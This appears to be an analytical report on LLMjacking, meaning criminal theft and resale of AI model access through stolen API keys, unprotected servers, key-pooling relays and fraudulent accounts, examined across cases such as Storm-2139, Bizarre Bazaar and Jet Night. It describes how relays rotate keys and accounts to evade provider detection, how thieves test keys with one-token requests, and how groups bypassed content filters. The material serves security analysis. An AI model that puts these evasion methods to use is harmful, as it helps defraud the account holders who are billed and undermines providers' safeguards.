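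Later in 2024, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* reported a tenfold rise in model requests during July. Sysdig has since widened its definition of LLMjacking to include the use of unprotected servers as well as stolen credentials (Morin, 2026, *LLMjacking*). Morin also notes that some attackers have moved from using the models already available in an account to trying to enable others. This counts against the prediction that attackers leave the account as they found it.

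### Who did what in Storm-2139

In late July 2024 Microsoft noticed that someone was using its customers' API keys to make images that its rules forbid. The keys gave access to the Azure OpenAI Service, which lets Microsoft's cloud customers use OpenAI's models. Microsoft investigated and found that the keys were stolen. Its account of the discovery starts with the images rather than a customer questioning a bill, so the charges may not have revealed the theft.

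Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) sorts the members into creators, providers and users. Creators wrote the tools. Providers adapted the tools and supplied them to customers, often with several levels of service and price. Users made the images. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) names four people, all of them accused of building or running the service:

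| Defendant | Apparent home | What Microsoft alleges the defendant had | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arian Yadegarnia | Iran | The image tool's website and code, and stolen Azure keys | Provider |
| Alan Krysiak | United Kingdom | A relay for Azure and other AI services, and stolen credentials | Provider |
| Phát Phùng Tấn | Vietnam | A relay for Azure and other AI services, and stolen credentials | Provider |
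| Ricky Yuen | Hong Kong | A relay for Google's cloud, and apparently stolen Google keys | Creator |

These are allegations in a civil suit, and the groups are less distinct than they sound. Microsoft introduced all four defendants as primary developers, but its diagram lists only Yuen as a creator. The diagram lists Yadegarnia as a provider, although he allegedly controlled the image tool's source code.

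Three of the four allegedly had their own version of the relay and credentials to run on it. Storm-2139 may have been several small relay businesses using the same software rather than one organisation with departments. Microsoft had a legal reason to describe a single organisation, because its racketeering claim depends on the defendants having formed an "enterprise". But Microsoft also alleges that they pooled money and equipment, and that at least two were known associates.

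The relay program has the same name as the one in Sysdig's case. That is no evidence of a link between the two groups, since anyone could copy the code.

### Where the keys came from

Masada, a lawyer in Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, wrote in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that the group's software exploited credentials collected from public websites, where customers had exposed them.

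Microsoft was more cautious in court. It alleged systematic theft from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, but acknowledged that it did not know exactly how the defendants got all the keys. It also found that at least one defendant had been active on a website where people trade breached data. That defendant could have bought keys there, though Microsoft does not allege this.

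After the case became public, several suspected members of the group wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. One email contained another hint of a trade in keys, naming a website that allegedly sold Azure keys. The sender also described a relay with more than 3,500 users and accused relay owners of stealing keys and lying about donations, apparently by pretending that people had given them the keys.

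A thief who sold keys to relay owners would fit the two-role market. But the writer may have wanted to deflect blame, and Microsoft has not said whether it confirmed any of these claims. People also use "selling keys" loosely to mean selling access through a relay, where the customer never receives a key.

### What Storm-2139 sold, and for how long

Customers got a simple program, detailed instructions and access to models through someone else's account. They used these to make thousands of images that Microsoft forbids, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

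The group's customers may have been paying for more than a discount, because many of them could not have bought the same access openly. Microsoft limited the Azure OpenAI Service to customers who met its criteria, and only approved customers could fully control the content filters. However, three of the seven users Microsoft sued did not appear to have made anything forbidden. Seven people are too few to describe the whole customer base, but some users may simply have wanted a cheap or easy way to reach the models.

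Microsoft dates the fraudulent use from 26 July to at least 17 September 2024, or 53 days. It alleges that the conspiracy began before July, so the first date may be when Microsoft started to collect evidence. The use continued for about seven weeks after Microsoft noticed it. Microsoft says it would have gone on longer if the company had not cancelled and replaced the customers' keys.

This gives some support to the prediction that late detection still helps. If the use was steady, cancelling every key on the third day would have prevented 94 per cent of it (1 − 3/53). But Microsoft gives no daily figures and no lifespan for any one key, and a relay that lost one key could have switched to another. The delay also seems to have come after detection, either because the investigation took time or because the group kept finding new keys.

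The cost to the victims is unclear. Microsoft put its loss at more than $5,000, but that is only the minimum it needed to sue under US computer-fraud law. It also alleged at least 2,500 acts of bypassing its controls, for which copyright law allows damages of $200 to $2,500 each. For 2,500 acts, a court could award between $500,000 and $6.25 million, but that range doesn't show how much the customers were charged.

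Nor do the dates reveal a hand-off time, because Microsoft does not say when anyone stole the keys.

### What has happened in the case

Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024. The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the service, and unsealed the case in January 2025. Members then speculated in their chat channels about who the ten were, and some posted personal details about Microsoft's lawyers.

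On 27 February 2025 Microsoft named the four defendants. It had also identified people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It dropped its claims against the person in Illinois for a similar reason but kept the right to refile them. It said it was preparing to refer the matter to police in the United States and elsewhere.

It is unclear whether the case has ended, or how. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a timeline with entries up to June 2026, says the seizure cut off the group's revenue but lists no judgment or arrest. The same timeline records prison sentences in Egypt and arrests in Nigeria in two phishing cases, so Microsoft would probably have mentioned a conviction in this one. Law360's public entry for the case, *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024), shows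 no outcome either, though a quiet settlement or dismissal might not appear there.

### Bizarre Bazaar and the 35,000 sessions

Pillar ran decoy AI servers in December 2025 and January 2026. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, report that the decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions at an average of 972 a day, which implies 36 days of recording.

Researchers describe Bizarre Bazaar as a supply chain with three stages. Bots search the internet for AI servers that require no login. Machines connected to silver.inc then test which models the servers run and how good their answers are. Finally, silver.inc sells access to models from more than 30 providers at 40 to 60 per cent below the normal price. It advertises on Discord and Telegram, and accepts PayPal and cryptocurrency.

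The 35,000 sessions came from several attackers, and Cohen and Fogel do not give a separate count for silver.inc. By late January, 60 per cent of the traffic came from a different attacker, who seemed to want a way into company networks and was looking for servers that connect AI models to a company's files, databases and other tools. The other 40 per cent would be about 390 sessions on an average day, split between silver.inc and everyone else, including bots that only scan. The tests Pillar attributes to silver.inc were also concentrated in a short period, so its share of the total may have been small.

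Pillar calls Bizarre Bazaar the first LLMjacking campaign to be both attributed and tied to a commercial marketplace. But Microsoft had described paid resale and named alleged sellers in the Storm-2139 case almost a year earlier. Pillar's claim holds up better if limited to campaigns against unprotected servers.

### How firmly the three stages connect

Pillar has reasonable evidence about who runs the shop. The site's administration page displays "Hiii I'm Hecker", and Pillar links that alias to a person who also uses other names. The site shares some technical settings with another AI service, which people had publicly accused of flooding its competitors with traffic.

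Both sites use the same nameservers, the machines that direct visitors to a website. This is weak evidence that the sites are connected, because the nameservers belong to the internet company Cloudflare, which assigns the same ones to many unrelated customers. The sites also have matching DMARC records, which help to stop people forging a site's email. That match would be good evidence if the records contained the same unusual contact address, but weak evidence if they contained only standard settings.

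All this concerns the shop's owner, but it doesn't establish that the owner tested the decoys. For that, Pillar relies on the tests having come from infrastructure tied to silver.inc. It advises companies to block a range of 256 neighbouring internet addresses that it associates with the operation. The site uses a "bulletproof" host, which ignores complaints about its customers. The thousands of abuse reports against this host suggest that it may also rent neighbouring addresses to unrelated criminals. A test from the same machine as the shop would therefore be much stronger evidence than a test from the same range.

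The evidence is weakest for the last link, from testing servers to selling access to them. Pillar could have checked this link by buying access from silver.inc, sending a request containing an unusual phrase, and watching for that phrase on a decoy server. Cohen and Fogel mention no such purchase, so we know that silver.inc sold model access and that someone probably connected to it tested unprotected servers, but not that customers' requests went to those servers.

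Silver.inc's catalogue is another reason for doubt. Many of the servers Pillar describes run free, downloadable models. These servers can't supply GPT or Claude, which run only on machines belonging to their makers and cloud partners. An unprotected company chatbot or a badly secured LiteLLM server containing its owner's keys might give access to a frontier model. But if silver.inc really offered 30 providers, it probably had other sources as well, such as stolen keys, fake accounts or ordinary purchases.

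Cohen and Fogel report no response from silver.inc or "Hecker", and the shop was still open when they published. Morin treats the case as confirming Sysdig's 2024 prediction that criminals would commercialise LLMjacking, but relies on Pillar's findings and adds no separate evidence about silver.inc.

### Whether the scanner was a supplier

Pillar presents the scanner, the validator and the marketplace as three interconnected actors. If the scanner found servers and sold the list to silver.inc, it would resemble a broker, with silver.inc as the operator.

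However, the first stage may not have involved a criminal supplier at all. The tests came an average of two to eight hours after public scanning of the servers. Anyone can find unprotected AI servers through public search engines that list machines reachable over the internet. Cohen and Fogel suggest that silver.inc either watched public results like these or did its own scanning. Either way, the shop would have found its targets without buying from a broker.

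The delay of two to eight hours may not be a hand-off time, because we would expect the same delay if silver.inc collected new results on a schedule, without anyone negotiating a price. If servers appeared in the results at random times, each would wait half the collection interval on average. Average delays of two to eight hours would therefore correspond to collecting results every four to sixteen hours.

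### Unprotected servers and stolen keys

Someone can use an unprotected server without stealing a credential. Pillar's decoys received placeholder keys, dummy values that only a server with no proper check would accept. This matters for the comparison with hijacked accounts because a broker needs something that other people lack. Anyone can find the address of an unprotected server, so a seller can't offer exclusive access and a buyer has little reason to pay for the address alone.

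The cost to the owner also differs, because a company that runs a downloaded model on its own or rented machine often pays the same whether the machine is busy or idle. An intruder may slow the service down or read private data without raising the bill, so a normal bill doesn't rule out an intrusion. Cohen and Fogel write that victims pay full retail price for the unauthorised use, but that applies only when the server forwards requests to a service that charges by usage.

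Such a server also has no key to revoke, so every intruder can keep using it until the owner adds a login or takes it off the public internet. Under the narrower definition of LLMjacking, which requires someone else's account and a bill to its owner, Storm-2139 qualifies because its customers used up balances that companies had paid for, but part of Bizarre Bazaar does not.

### Two roles, or one business with several functions

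The known division of work looks like this:

| Stage | Storm-2139 | Bizarre Bazaar |
|---|---|---|
| Getting access | Allegedly the group itself, but the source of some keys is unknown | Bots, run by silver.inc or by others |
| Testing access | Unknown | Machines that Pillar ties to silver.inc |
| Selling the use of models | Several providers with relays | silver.inc |
| Using the models | Seven users sued, others unidentified | Unidentified customers |

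On this evidence, neither case fits the two-role market of broker and operator well. A ransomware group that buys network access takes control of it, whereas a relay's customer buys only a model's answers and the relay owner keeps control of the key. A relay owner who also stole the key acts as both broker and operator.

Paying customers are not evidence for the first prediction, since a thief who ran the whole business alone would have them too. Storm-2139's customers come closest to being real operators. Microsoft alleges that the users it sued knew their access was unauthorised, and four of them allegedly used it for purposes they could not have pursued openly. But they depended for every request on providers who could cut them off at any time, and they had no key to resell.

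The clearest division of labour in Storm-2139 was between whoever wrote the tools and the people who adapted and ran them, much as infostealer developers supply malware to the people who steal logins. This division lets less skilled criminals enter the trade, but it doesn't require anyone to sell stolen access.

Bizarre Bazaar may have needed even fewer people. One person with two scripts and a website could have collected server addresses, tested them and sold the result, but three separate businesses could have produced the same traffic. Cohen and Fogel's evidence shows that the work had three steps more clearly than it shows who did each one.

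### What the reseller adds

A reseller makes stolen access usable by people who couldn't steal it or wouldn't know how to use a key. Storm-2139's customers did not have to write any code. Silver.inc's customers could reach many companies' models in one place, as legitimate services such as OpenRouter also allow. The most visible difference to customers may have been the price.

The Fable 5.2 request that costs 7.2 cents at Anthropic's prices would cost between 2.9 and 4.3 cents at silver.inc's advertised discounts. A shop that paid full price would lose money on every request, so silver.inc presumably got much of its supply for less. Theft is one explanation, but silver.inc could also have used free credits or fake accounts, or given customers a cheaper model than they ordered.

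Reselling access through a relay also avoids some of the problems that make stolen network access hard to trade. A customer can pay a small amount, check that the relay works and then decide whether to spend more, so they need neither escrow nor a seller with a long reputation. When a key stops working, the relay owner bears the loss but can spread it over many keys and customers. Relays that appeared later in 2026 took this approach much further.

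A reseller's business may also survive the loss of its stolen keys. Microsoft replaced the keys in September 2024, but alleged that the defendants kept communicating to further the scheme until at least January 2025. It warned that they would probably resume if they obtained more keys. The defendants still had the software and presumably many of their customers, so Microsoft also targeted the website.

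## Jet Night and the relays that pool stolen keys

Jet Night is a relay that sells unlimited use of frontier models for about $60 a month. *The Rise of LLMJacking*, a report by Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant dated 2 November 2026, describes Jet Night's best-documented theft. Someone used stolen keys to send more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, costing the victim nearly $1 million.

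Mandiant and Unit 42 respond to break-ins on behalf of victims. Their cases therefore include figures for the victim's bill and some idea of how fast a stolen key reaches a relay, both of which were missing from the Storm-2139 and Bizarre Bazaar cases.

### What a relay does

A relay's owner has to obtain keys, forward requests and charge customers, but much of the daily work goes into keeping enough keys working. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes owners replacing accounts before the provider flags them, spreading requests across the rest, and adapting whenever the provider changes how it detects abuse.

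The relay keeps the stolen provider keys and gives each customer a different key, which works only at the relay. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* that this lets the relay run its own logins, usage limits and charges.

A relay charging a tenth of Anthropic's price would sell the 7.2-cent document summary for 0.72 cents. The customer's program sends the document to the relay, which checks the customer's balance, picks a stolen key from its pool and forwards the request to Anthropic. Anthropic returns the summary and adds 7.2 cents to the victim's bill. The relay passes the summary on and deducts 0.72 cents from the customer's balance. Anthropic can see the victim's key and the relay's internet address, but not who the customer is.

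Anyone can download software that pools keys. Willison (2026), summarising an investigation by Matt Lenhard, names one-api and its offshoot new-api as the usual choices. Both are legitimate programs for spreading requests across several keys. New-api has been downloaded about 1.25 million times, according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026), so finding it on a server is weak evidence of theft. Unit 42 had better evidence because it connected huge numbers of malicious requests to domains running new-api. One server linked to an attack also hosted a shop that listed prices for different models.

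Some relay customers are academic researchers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 relays whose addresses appear in 187 research papers, mostly by researchers at institutions in places such as China, where some models are unavailable. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17. This doesn't show that the relays used stolen keys, but their customers would have had trouble checking.

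### What the customer gets, and what the relay can hide

A relay can sell the use of one stolen key to thousands of people without cheating any of them, because customers never hold the key and aren't promised exclusive access. Exclusivity, which is hard to guarantee in the trade in network access, is still a problem between thieves and relays. A thief could sell the same key to two relays, and each would then reach the account's limits sooner and face a greater risk that the owner notices.

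Customers can't easily check which model answered them, so a relay can charge for an expensive model and send the request to a cheap one. Qian cites research from Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in which a model sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37 per cent on a medical test when accessed via relay, compared with about 84 per cent through Google's official service.

The relay can also read everything that passes through it. Some Chinese developers told Qian that relays use low prices to attract customers and make their real profit by selling records of customers' conversations, which other companies could use to train models. Qian could not verify how common this is. Customers may also have their credentials stolen. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* cites a study of 428 services that forward AI requests, which found that 18 of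 them misused credentials customers had sent through them.

### Why losing one key doesn't stop the service

Suppose a relay needs at least one working key, and each key has a 50 per cent chance of lasting the day. A relay with a single key would fail every other day on average. If it starts each day with ten keys, and they fail independently, the chance of losing all of them is:

(1/2)^10 = 1/1,024

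That is about once in three years. In practice, a relay needs more than one key to handle its traffic, and its keys often fail together. Keys stolen from one hosting company may all stop working when the company tells its customers to replace them. A provider that recognises a relay's internet address can also look for other accounts that receive requests from that address.

*Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Jet Night announced several outages on its Telegram channel, and that Google's researchers think they probably happened because victims discovered the break-ins and revoked their keys. If the researchers are right, Jet Night's pool was sometimes too small, or too many of its keys came from the same place.

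A relay that loses half of its ten keys every day needs five new ones a day. Because it depends on a steady supply rather than on any particular key, a regular arrangement with a thief would suit it better than occasional auctions. Ransomware groups and their brokers form ongoing partnerships for a similar reason.

The effect on thieves may be just as important. Someone who steals a company's key no longer has to find a buyer who wants that company's access, because any key for a popular model can be sold. Read and McCarthy argue that this market makes stolen keys easy to turn into money and probably leads more criminals to steal them.

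### Checking the Jet Night figures

Markovic, Duggan (2026), in *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking*, and Antipov (2026), in *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов*, all report more than 500,000 requests in less than eight hours and nearly $1 million. These news accounts all rely on Google's report, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm the figures.

If the whole bill came from those requests, the sums are:

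$1,000,000 / 500,000 requests = $2 per request

$1,000,000 / 8 hours = $125,000 per hour

500,000 requests / 28,800 seconds ≈ 17 requests per second

$1,000,000 / $60 ≈ 16,700 monthly subscriptions

The bill was a little less than $1 million for a little more than 500,000 requests, so the true cost per request would be slightly under $2.

Two dollars is a lot for one request, but possible. Google does not name the models, but at Fable 5.2's prices, for example, a request with 200,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens would cost $1.60 + $0.40 = $2. The input would be roughly 150,000 words, about as long as a long novel. A programming agent can send this much when it includes a large part of a project and the record of its earlier steps, and it may do so at every step.

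Relays can make such requests more expensive for the victim. Providers usually charge much less for text the same account sent recently, because they can reuse some of the work. Qian points out that a relay that keeps switching accounts often loses this discount, so an agent's long history is billed at full price each time.

There is still reason to doubt that the whole million came from those eight hours. Unit 42 says relays can generate tens of millions of requests a day and hundreds of thousands of dollars in fees, which is less than ten cents per request. Even at ten cents each, 500,000 requests would cost $50,000.

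Google's own summary also seems oddly understated if a victim lost nearly $1 million in a third of a day. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes the researchers as describing charges "exceeding $100,000 in a single day" and totals reaching $1 million before anyone revoked the access. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports the requests and the bill in separate sentences, without tying them to the same incident.

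The requests may have been unusually long, or the eight hours may have been the busiest part of a longer theft. The figure of $125,000 an hour therefore depends on the assumption that there was a single theft lasting eight hours, but the number of subscriptions needed to match the bill does not.

This loss isn't typical, either. Google has not published the number of incidents or victims, and Duggan notes that the figures describe large cases Google chose to show. Kirk mentions a software architect with an unexpected $25,000 bill and an organisation that lost nearly $1 million. Unit 42 also reports charges of nearly $1 million in its own cases. Some of these may be the same victim, so they can't be counted as three separate million-dollar thefts.

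### Why the relay can profit anyway

A relay that paid the official price for every request would lose money on almost every active Jet Night subscriber. At $2 per request, a customer would use up the $60 subscription after 30 requests. With stolen keys, the owner pays only to get the keys and run the service, while the victim is billed for the requests.

Nobody has published the number of Jet Night's subscribers. An email in the Storm-2139 case attributed 3,500 users to another relay. If Jet Night had as many subscribers, they would bring in $210,000 a month, or $7,000 a day. In eight hours Jet Night would earn about $2,330, while the victim lost nearly $1 million, or about $430 for each dollar of revenue.

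Under the same assumption, 500,000 requests from 3,500 people is about 143 each, or one every three to four minutes for eight hours. Few people would type that much, but a programming agent could easily send requests at that rate. A smaller number of very heavy users is just as likely, and some could be resellers with their own customers.

Unlimited plans are especially wasteful because an extra request costs the customer nothing. A customer might run an agent all night for a result worth 50 cents to them and add hundreds of dollars to the victim's bill. A relay that charges for each request at a tenth of the official price discourages some of this. It would take in $100,000 from use worth $1 million at official prices, so victims would lose $10 for each dollar the relay received.

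The bill overstates the loss to society, because part of the provider's price is profit and the relay's customers get some benefit from the answers. The victim pays the provider unless the provider cancels the charges and absorbs the cost of the computing. The relay's owner has no reason to care which of them pays. Unit 42 says victims have very little chance of recovering the money.

By the same numbers, a thief who sells a key probably gets very little of what it can cost the victim. If one key carried all of the imaginary relay's traffic for eight hours, the relay's owner could pay at most $2,330 for it without losing money, even if the victim's bill reached $1 million. A thief might earn more by opening a relay than by selling keys to one, but would then have to find customers and keep the service running.

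Markovic reports that Google's researchers believe Jet Night can make money only with stolen keys, because a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. The price alone doesn't establish this, since Jet Night could also cut its costs in the ways open to silver.inc or by splitting one subscription among several people, and some subscribers may hardly use the service. The stolen keys that investigators connected to Jet Night are much better evidence than the price.

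### Whether the thief and the relay owner are different people

Google's researchers found a "division of labor" between criminals who break into companies and others who run relays. In one investigation, two separate clusters of activity cooperated to break into a company's AI systems and make money from them, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*.

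This is the best support so far for the prediction that the thief and the user are different parties. It comes from investigators who examined the intrusion, and it concerns the handover itself, which Shah and colleagues could only infer from gaps and changes of address. But cooperation doesn't establish a sale, because the two clusters could have shared the income or belonged to one organisation.

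It's also unclear who sent the 500,000 requests. Markovic writes that they came from a criminal who supplied Jet Night with stolen keys, which would mean the relay had at least one supplier who may have been an outsider. Duggan attributes them to Jet Night itself, in which case the incident shows only that the relay used the keys.

According to Unit 42, access brokers sell company developers' accounts on criminal marketplaces, and a relay owner could use a privileged account to create keys. This would be even closer to the older trade with ransomware groups, because the account belongs to a particular company and can be used to create new keys after the first one stops working. It could also be worth a broker's price. In the earlier example, an account that supplied the relay for a week would support $49,000 of revenue, while ordinary user access to a company network typically costs $500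 to $5,000.

But Unit 42 gives no prices and doesn't describe a case in which a relay owner bought one of these accounts. It also says that stealing existing keys is more direct. Buying developer accounts is therefore a plausible source of supply, but nobody knows how large it is.

In other cases, one party seems to do everything. A group Google calls UNC6993 got into a company's cloud through a misconfigured key for a service account, which is an account used by a program instead of a person. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) adds that UNC6993 ran a fake sign-up portal for a group of AI users. People pasted in data containing a working access token, which let the attackers bypass the visitors' passwords and second login checks.

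UNC6993 then ran up charges of more than $100,000. According to that description, it both stole access and exploited it, though customers or partners may have sent some of the requests. TechRadar reports another case in which an attacker set up public relays and offered several companies' models under the name D1337-KAIROS. Google's description suggests that the same attacker also broke into the account, in which case the attacker both stole access and resold it.

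According to Qian, participants in the wider relay market do specialise. Most handle only one or two steps, and almost nobody runs the whole chain from obtaining accounts to serving customers. However, the suppliers Qian describes mostly sell accounts they have registered or acquired in bulk. Willison's summary of Lenhard's work lists abused free trials, unprotected customer-service chatbots and stolen credit cards as sources of access, but not stolen API keys. Specialisation in the relay trade is therefore well supported, but it's less certain that thieves of business keys are a large part of that trade.

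Part of the difference probably comes from where the researchers looked. Google and Unit 42 hear from companies that received enormous bills, so they see stolen keys. Researchers who study relay shops and their suppliers see more of the cheap accounts that leave no victim with a reason to call an incident responder.

### Minutes in some cases, days in others

Unit 42 responded to cases in which attackers took accidentally exposed credentials and added them to a relay within minutes. That is too fast for an open sale, but it is possible if the thief runs the relay or has a standing arrangement with its operator.

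These cases are therefore stronger evidence against the predicted pause than against the idea of two parties. A relay could let regular suppliers submit keys to its pool, test each key and pay later according to how much use it provided. That would still be a market, but with almost no delay.

Thieves can also pause, as the key that Wiz tracked was quiet for four days. That key was stolen from inside a compromised platform, whereas Unit 42's fast cases began with accidentally exposed credentials. This difference fits the idea that thieves hurry when rivals can find the same key, but neither firm reports enough cases to test it.

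### When the victim loses the money

In the eight-hour version of the Jet Night case, detecting the theft several days later, or even the next day, would have been too late to reduce the bill. If the charges grew at a steady rate, stopping the theft after two hours would have avoided 75 per cent of the bill, and stopping it after six hours would have avoided 25 per cent. Only a spending cap or a fast automatic alert could have made much difference, since a monthly invoice would have arrived long after the theft ended.

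It is harder to tell how quickly charges grew in the other cases. Google reports that UNC6993's charges passed $100,000 quickly but gives no number of hours. TechRadar says costs can reach six figures in six minutes, but that claim does not appear in the passages it quotes from Google. In a passage that Muncaster quotes, Google describes large spikes in charges "in a matter of hours". The victims Unit 42 describes lost nearly $1 million before discovery, but Unit 42 doesn't say how long that took.

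If the theft lasted for days, finding it halfway through could still have saved about half the money. But the owner has the best chance of avoiding the whole bill before the key is heavily used, as in Wiz's case. Once a relay with thousands of customers starts using a key, the owner may have only hours to respond.

An attacker with wider access can also do damage that doesn't appear on the AI bill. Antipov reports that intruders searched private code and databases for more passwords and created hidden accounts so they could return. Ending those intrusions after a week could prevent later thefts, even if the AI charges had already peaked. The prediction that harm comes late therefore fits a stolen cloud account better than a single API key.

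### Quiet tests and noisy use

The prediction that users stay quiet is least accurate in the relay cases. Seventeen requests a second for eight hours and a six-figure charge in a day are both conspicuous. Customers decide how much they send, so a relay's owner has little control over the volume unless the relay limits them.

Thieves seem to avoid attention while they test and store a key, then stop bothering once a relay is earning money from it. One group collected companies' keys from public code and checked them by requesting a single token of output. The victim's detection tools missed these checks, according to *LLMjacking: Why Cheap Unlimited AI Is a Red Flag* (David, 2026), a security engineer's close reading of Google's report. Wiz saw a similar change, from at most 120 requests a day to hundreds of thousands.

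Some attackers hide where the requests go, even during heavy use. Markovic reports that in one resale operation, newapi.pro, the attacker registered a domain that resembled the name of one of the victim's internal machines. Someone who glanced at the records might have taken the traffic for the company's own. But the operation used up the victim's quotas to serve paying customers, and staff whose requests started to fail would have had a reason to investigate.

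Nor do attackers reliably leave the account as they found it:

| Case | What the attacker changed or set up | Known cost |
|---|---|---|
| UNC6993 | Tried to create more API keys and switch on related services | More than $100,000 |
| Unnamed attacker with paid models | Signed victims up to pay for expensive models, then kept creating and deleting service accounts | Not published |
| D1337-KAIROS | Enabled AI agents and set up public relays | Not published |
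| newapi.pro | Registered a lookalike domain; no account changes known | Not published |
| Jet Night | No account changes known | Nearly $1 million |

TechRadar quotes a statement that UNC6993 "attempted to generate additional API keys", so some of the attempts may have failed. Even failed attempts count against the prediction, because an intruder who wanted to avoid the owner's notice would not have made them.

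The attacker in the second row created and deleted service accounts to get around limits on how fast each could send requests. The attacker also tracked the cost on the victim's billing page and carried on. Sugue reports that in several other incidents, the victim had never activated the AI services the attacker used. An owner who has never activated these services may not be watching for AI charges, but any request to a model should look suspicious, so a simple alert could work very well.

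Someone stealing AI access often gains more from making changes like these than from leaving the account alone. A new key might still work after the owner revokes the old one, and new models and service accounts let a relay sell more. By contrast, a mailbox intruder who changes the password gains little and risks discovery, which is probably why Shah and colleagues rarely saw it happen.

The changes also depend on what the thief stole. A plain API key usually lets its holder send requests but not create accounts or alter billing, so the lack of known changes in the Jet Night case is not good evidence that the thieves held back. UNC6993 had access to the cloud account behind the keys and tried to expand what it could use. Unit 42 warns that someone with the same kind of access, through a privileged developer account, can remove billing limits and turn off alerts, but it does not count how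 many thieves have done so.

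## Relays supplied by fake accounts and free credits

A relay can operate without stolen keys by opening accounts under false names, or buying them from someone who has, and using up the free credit that AI and cloud companies give new customers. Nobody breaks into an account, so there is no dwell time to measure and no business gets an unexpected charge. Research that starts from hijacked accounts would miss this supply completely.

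### Selling free credit

Poison Claude, a relay, explains its low prices on its own website. According to Okta's *Free tokens for sale*, it buys accounts that come with bonus credit, pools them and charges customers 5 to 15 per cent of the official price. Amazon, for example, was offering new cloud customers $100 of credit to spend on AI models, and another $100 for completing certain tasks. Okta thinks fraudulent sign-ups probably supplied the accounts.

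Poison Claude charges customers $5 to $15 for each $100 of credit they use, so the relay makes money only if an account costs less than that. As in the trade between brokers and ransomware groups, one party sells the account and another uses it, but here the seller has created the account instead of stealing it.

The relay's operators accidentally left open a status page that listed 881 users, 872 of them active. Kirk takes this to mean nearly 900 people were using the service. But "active" may only mean that the relay hadn't closed their accounts, since it would be remarkable if 99 per cent of everyone who had ever signed up were still using it.

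Ecomagent, a similar service with fewer than 1,000 users, says it relies on credits for startups, which are much larger. Anthropic gives approved startups $25,000 to $100,000, and Google gives up to $350,000. An example in Ecomagent's instructions contained an identifier from Google's cloud, but Okta found none when it tested the service, so Ecomagent may have changed suppliers.

Okta also recorded more than 105,000 automated attempts from 251 internet addresses to sign up for free trials at an AI video company. Okta's report dates them from June 2023 to July 2026, while Kirk says they took place within one month of 2026. The year 2023 is probably a misprint for 2026, in which case bots made about 3,500 attempts a day. Okta doesn't say how many succeeded.

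Free access is also available without an account. Hou and colleagues describe a program that turns the customer-service chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle into a programming assistant. They found 513 open-source projects that repackage free AI services in this way, 93 per cent of them created in 2026. About 19 per cent of the routes they traced through this software could choose between several accounts or rotate them, which lets one person use several free allowances. The study counted programs rather than businesses, and some people may run the software only for themselves. However, 58 of the 62 AI services with published terms prohibited at least one of the practices involved.

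### The accounts used to copy Claude

The largest known networks of fake accounts served companies that wanted to train their own models. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude:

| Company | Exchanges | What it allegedly wanted to copy |
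|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Programming by AI agents, use of tools |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Agents' reasoning, programming, computer use, vision |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe replies |

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. It traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers. MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. The post describes this evidence without publishing it and includes no response from the three companies. Anthropic also competes with them and uses the case to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. Just Security reports that OpenAI, another competitor, made a similar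 accusation, telling a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

An account that Anthropic calls fraudulent can still be paid for. The accounts broke its terms and regional restrictions, but DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, which suggests that somebody was paying for at least some of them. The free credit for new developers would have covered little of the use. Qian puts it at $5 per account, so 24,000 accounts would have had $120,000 between them, or three-quarters of a cent for each of the 16 million exchanges. The document summary that costs 7.2 cents at Fable 5.2's prices would need almost ten times that, and programming agents usually send much longer requests. The companies or their suppliers must have paid for much of the use, found larger credits or shared subscriptions.

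According to Anthropic, the developers reached Claude through commercial relays. One relay network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, replaced those that Anthropic banned, and mixed the copying with other customers' requests to make it harder to detect. Qian objects that Anthropic and the White House treat such networks as something a few Chinese AI companies designed for copying. Qian says they belong to a much larger market that serves students, academics and ordinary programmers. Anthropic's description of the mixed traffic supports Qian. The AI companies seem to have been unusually large customers of relays that also served many others.

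### Why people buy from relays

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, citing national security. In September 2025 it also barred companies anywhere in the world majority-owned by firms from unsupported regions. People in China need a foreign phone number and payment card to register, and since April 2026 Anthropic has asked some customers for an identity document and a live selfie. A relay's customers in China can skip these steps and pay through WeChat or Alipay.

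Many programmers in China want Claude even though capable Chinese models are easy to get. WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* reports that academics and engineers at several technology companies preferred Claude for writing code.

Price is the other attraction. Qian found that relays usually charged one yuan for a dollar's worth of use, about 14 cents. Lenhard's *An inside look at the relay market powering token resellers and fraud* found a package that offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan. At roughly seven yuan to the dollar, that is about $60, or less than two cents for each dollar of official use. (The article's own figure of $0.13 appears to be 0.13 yuan.)

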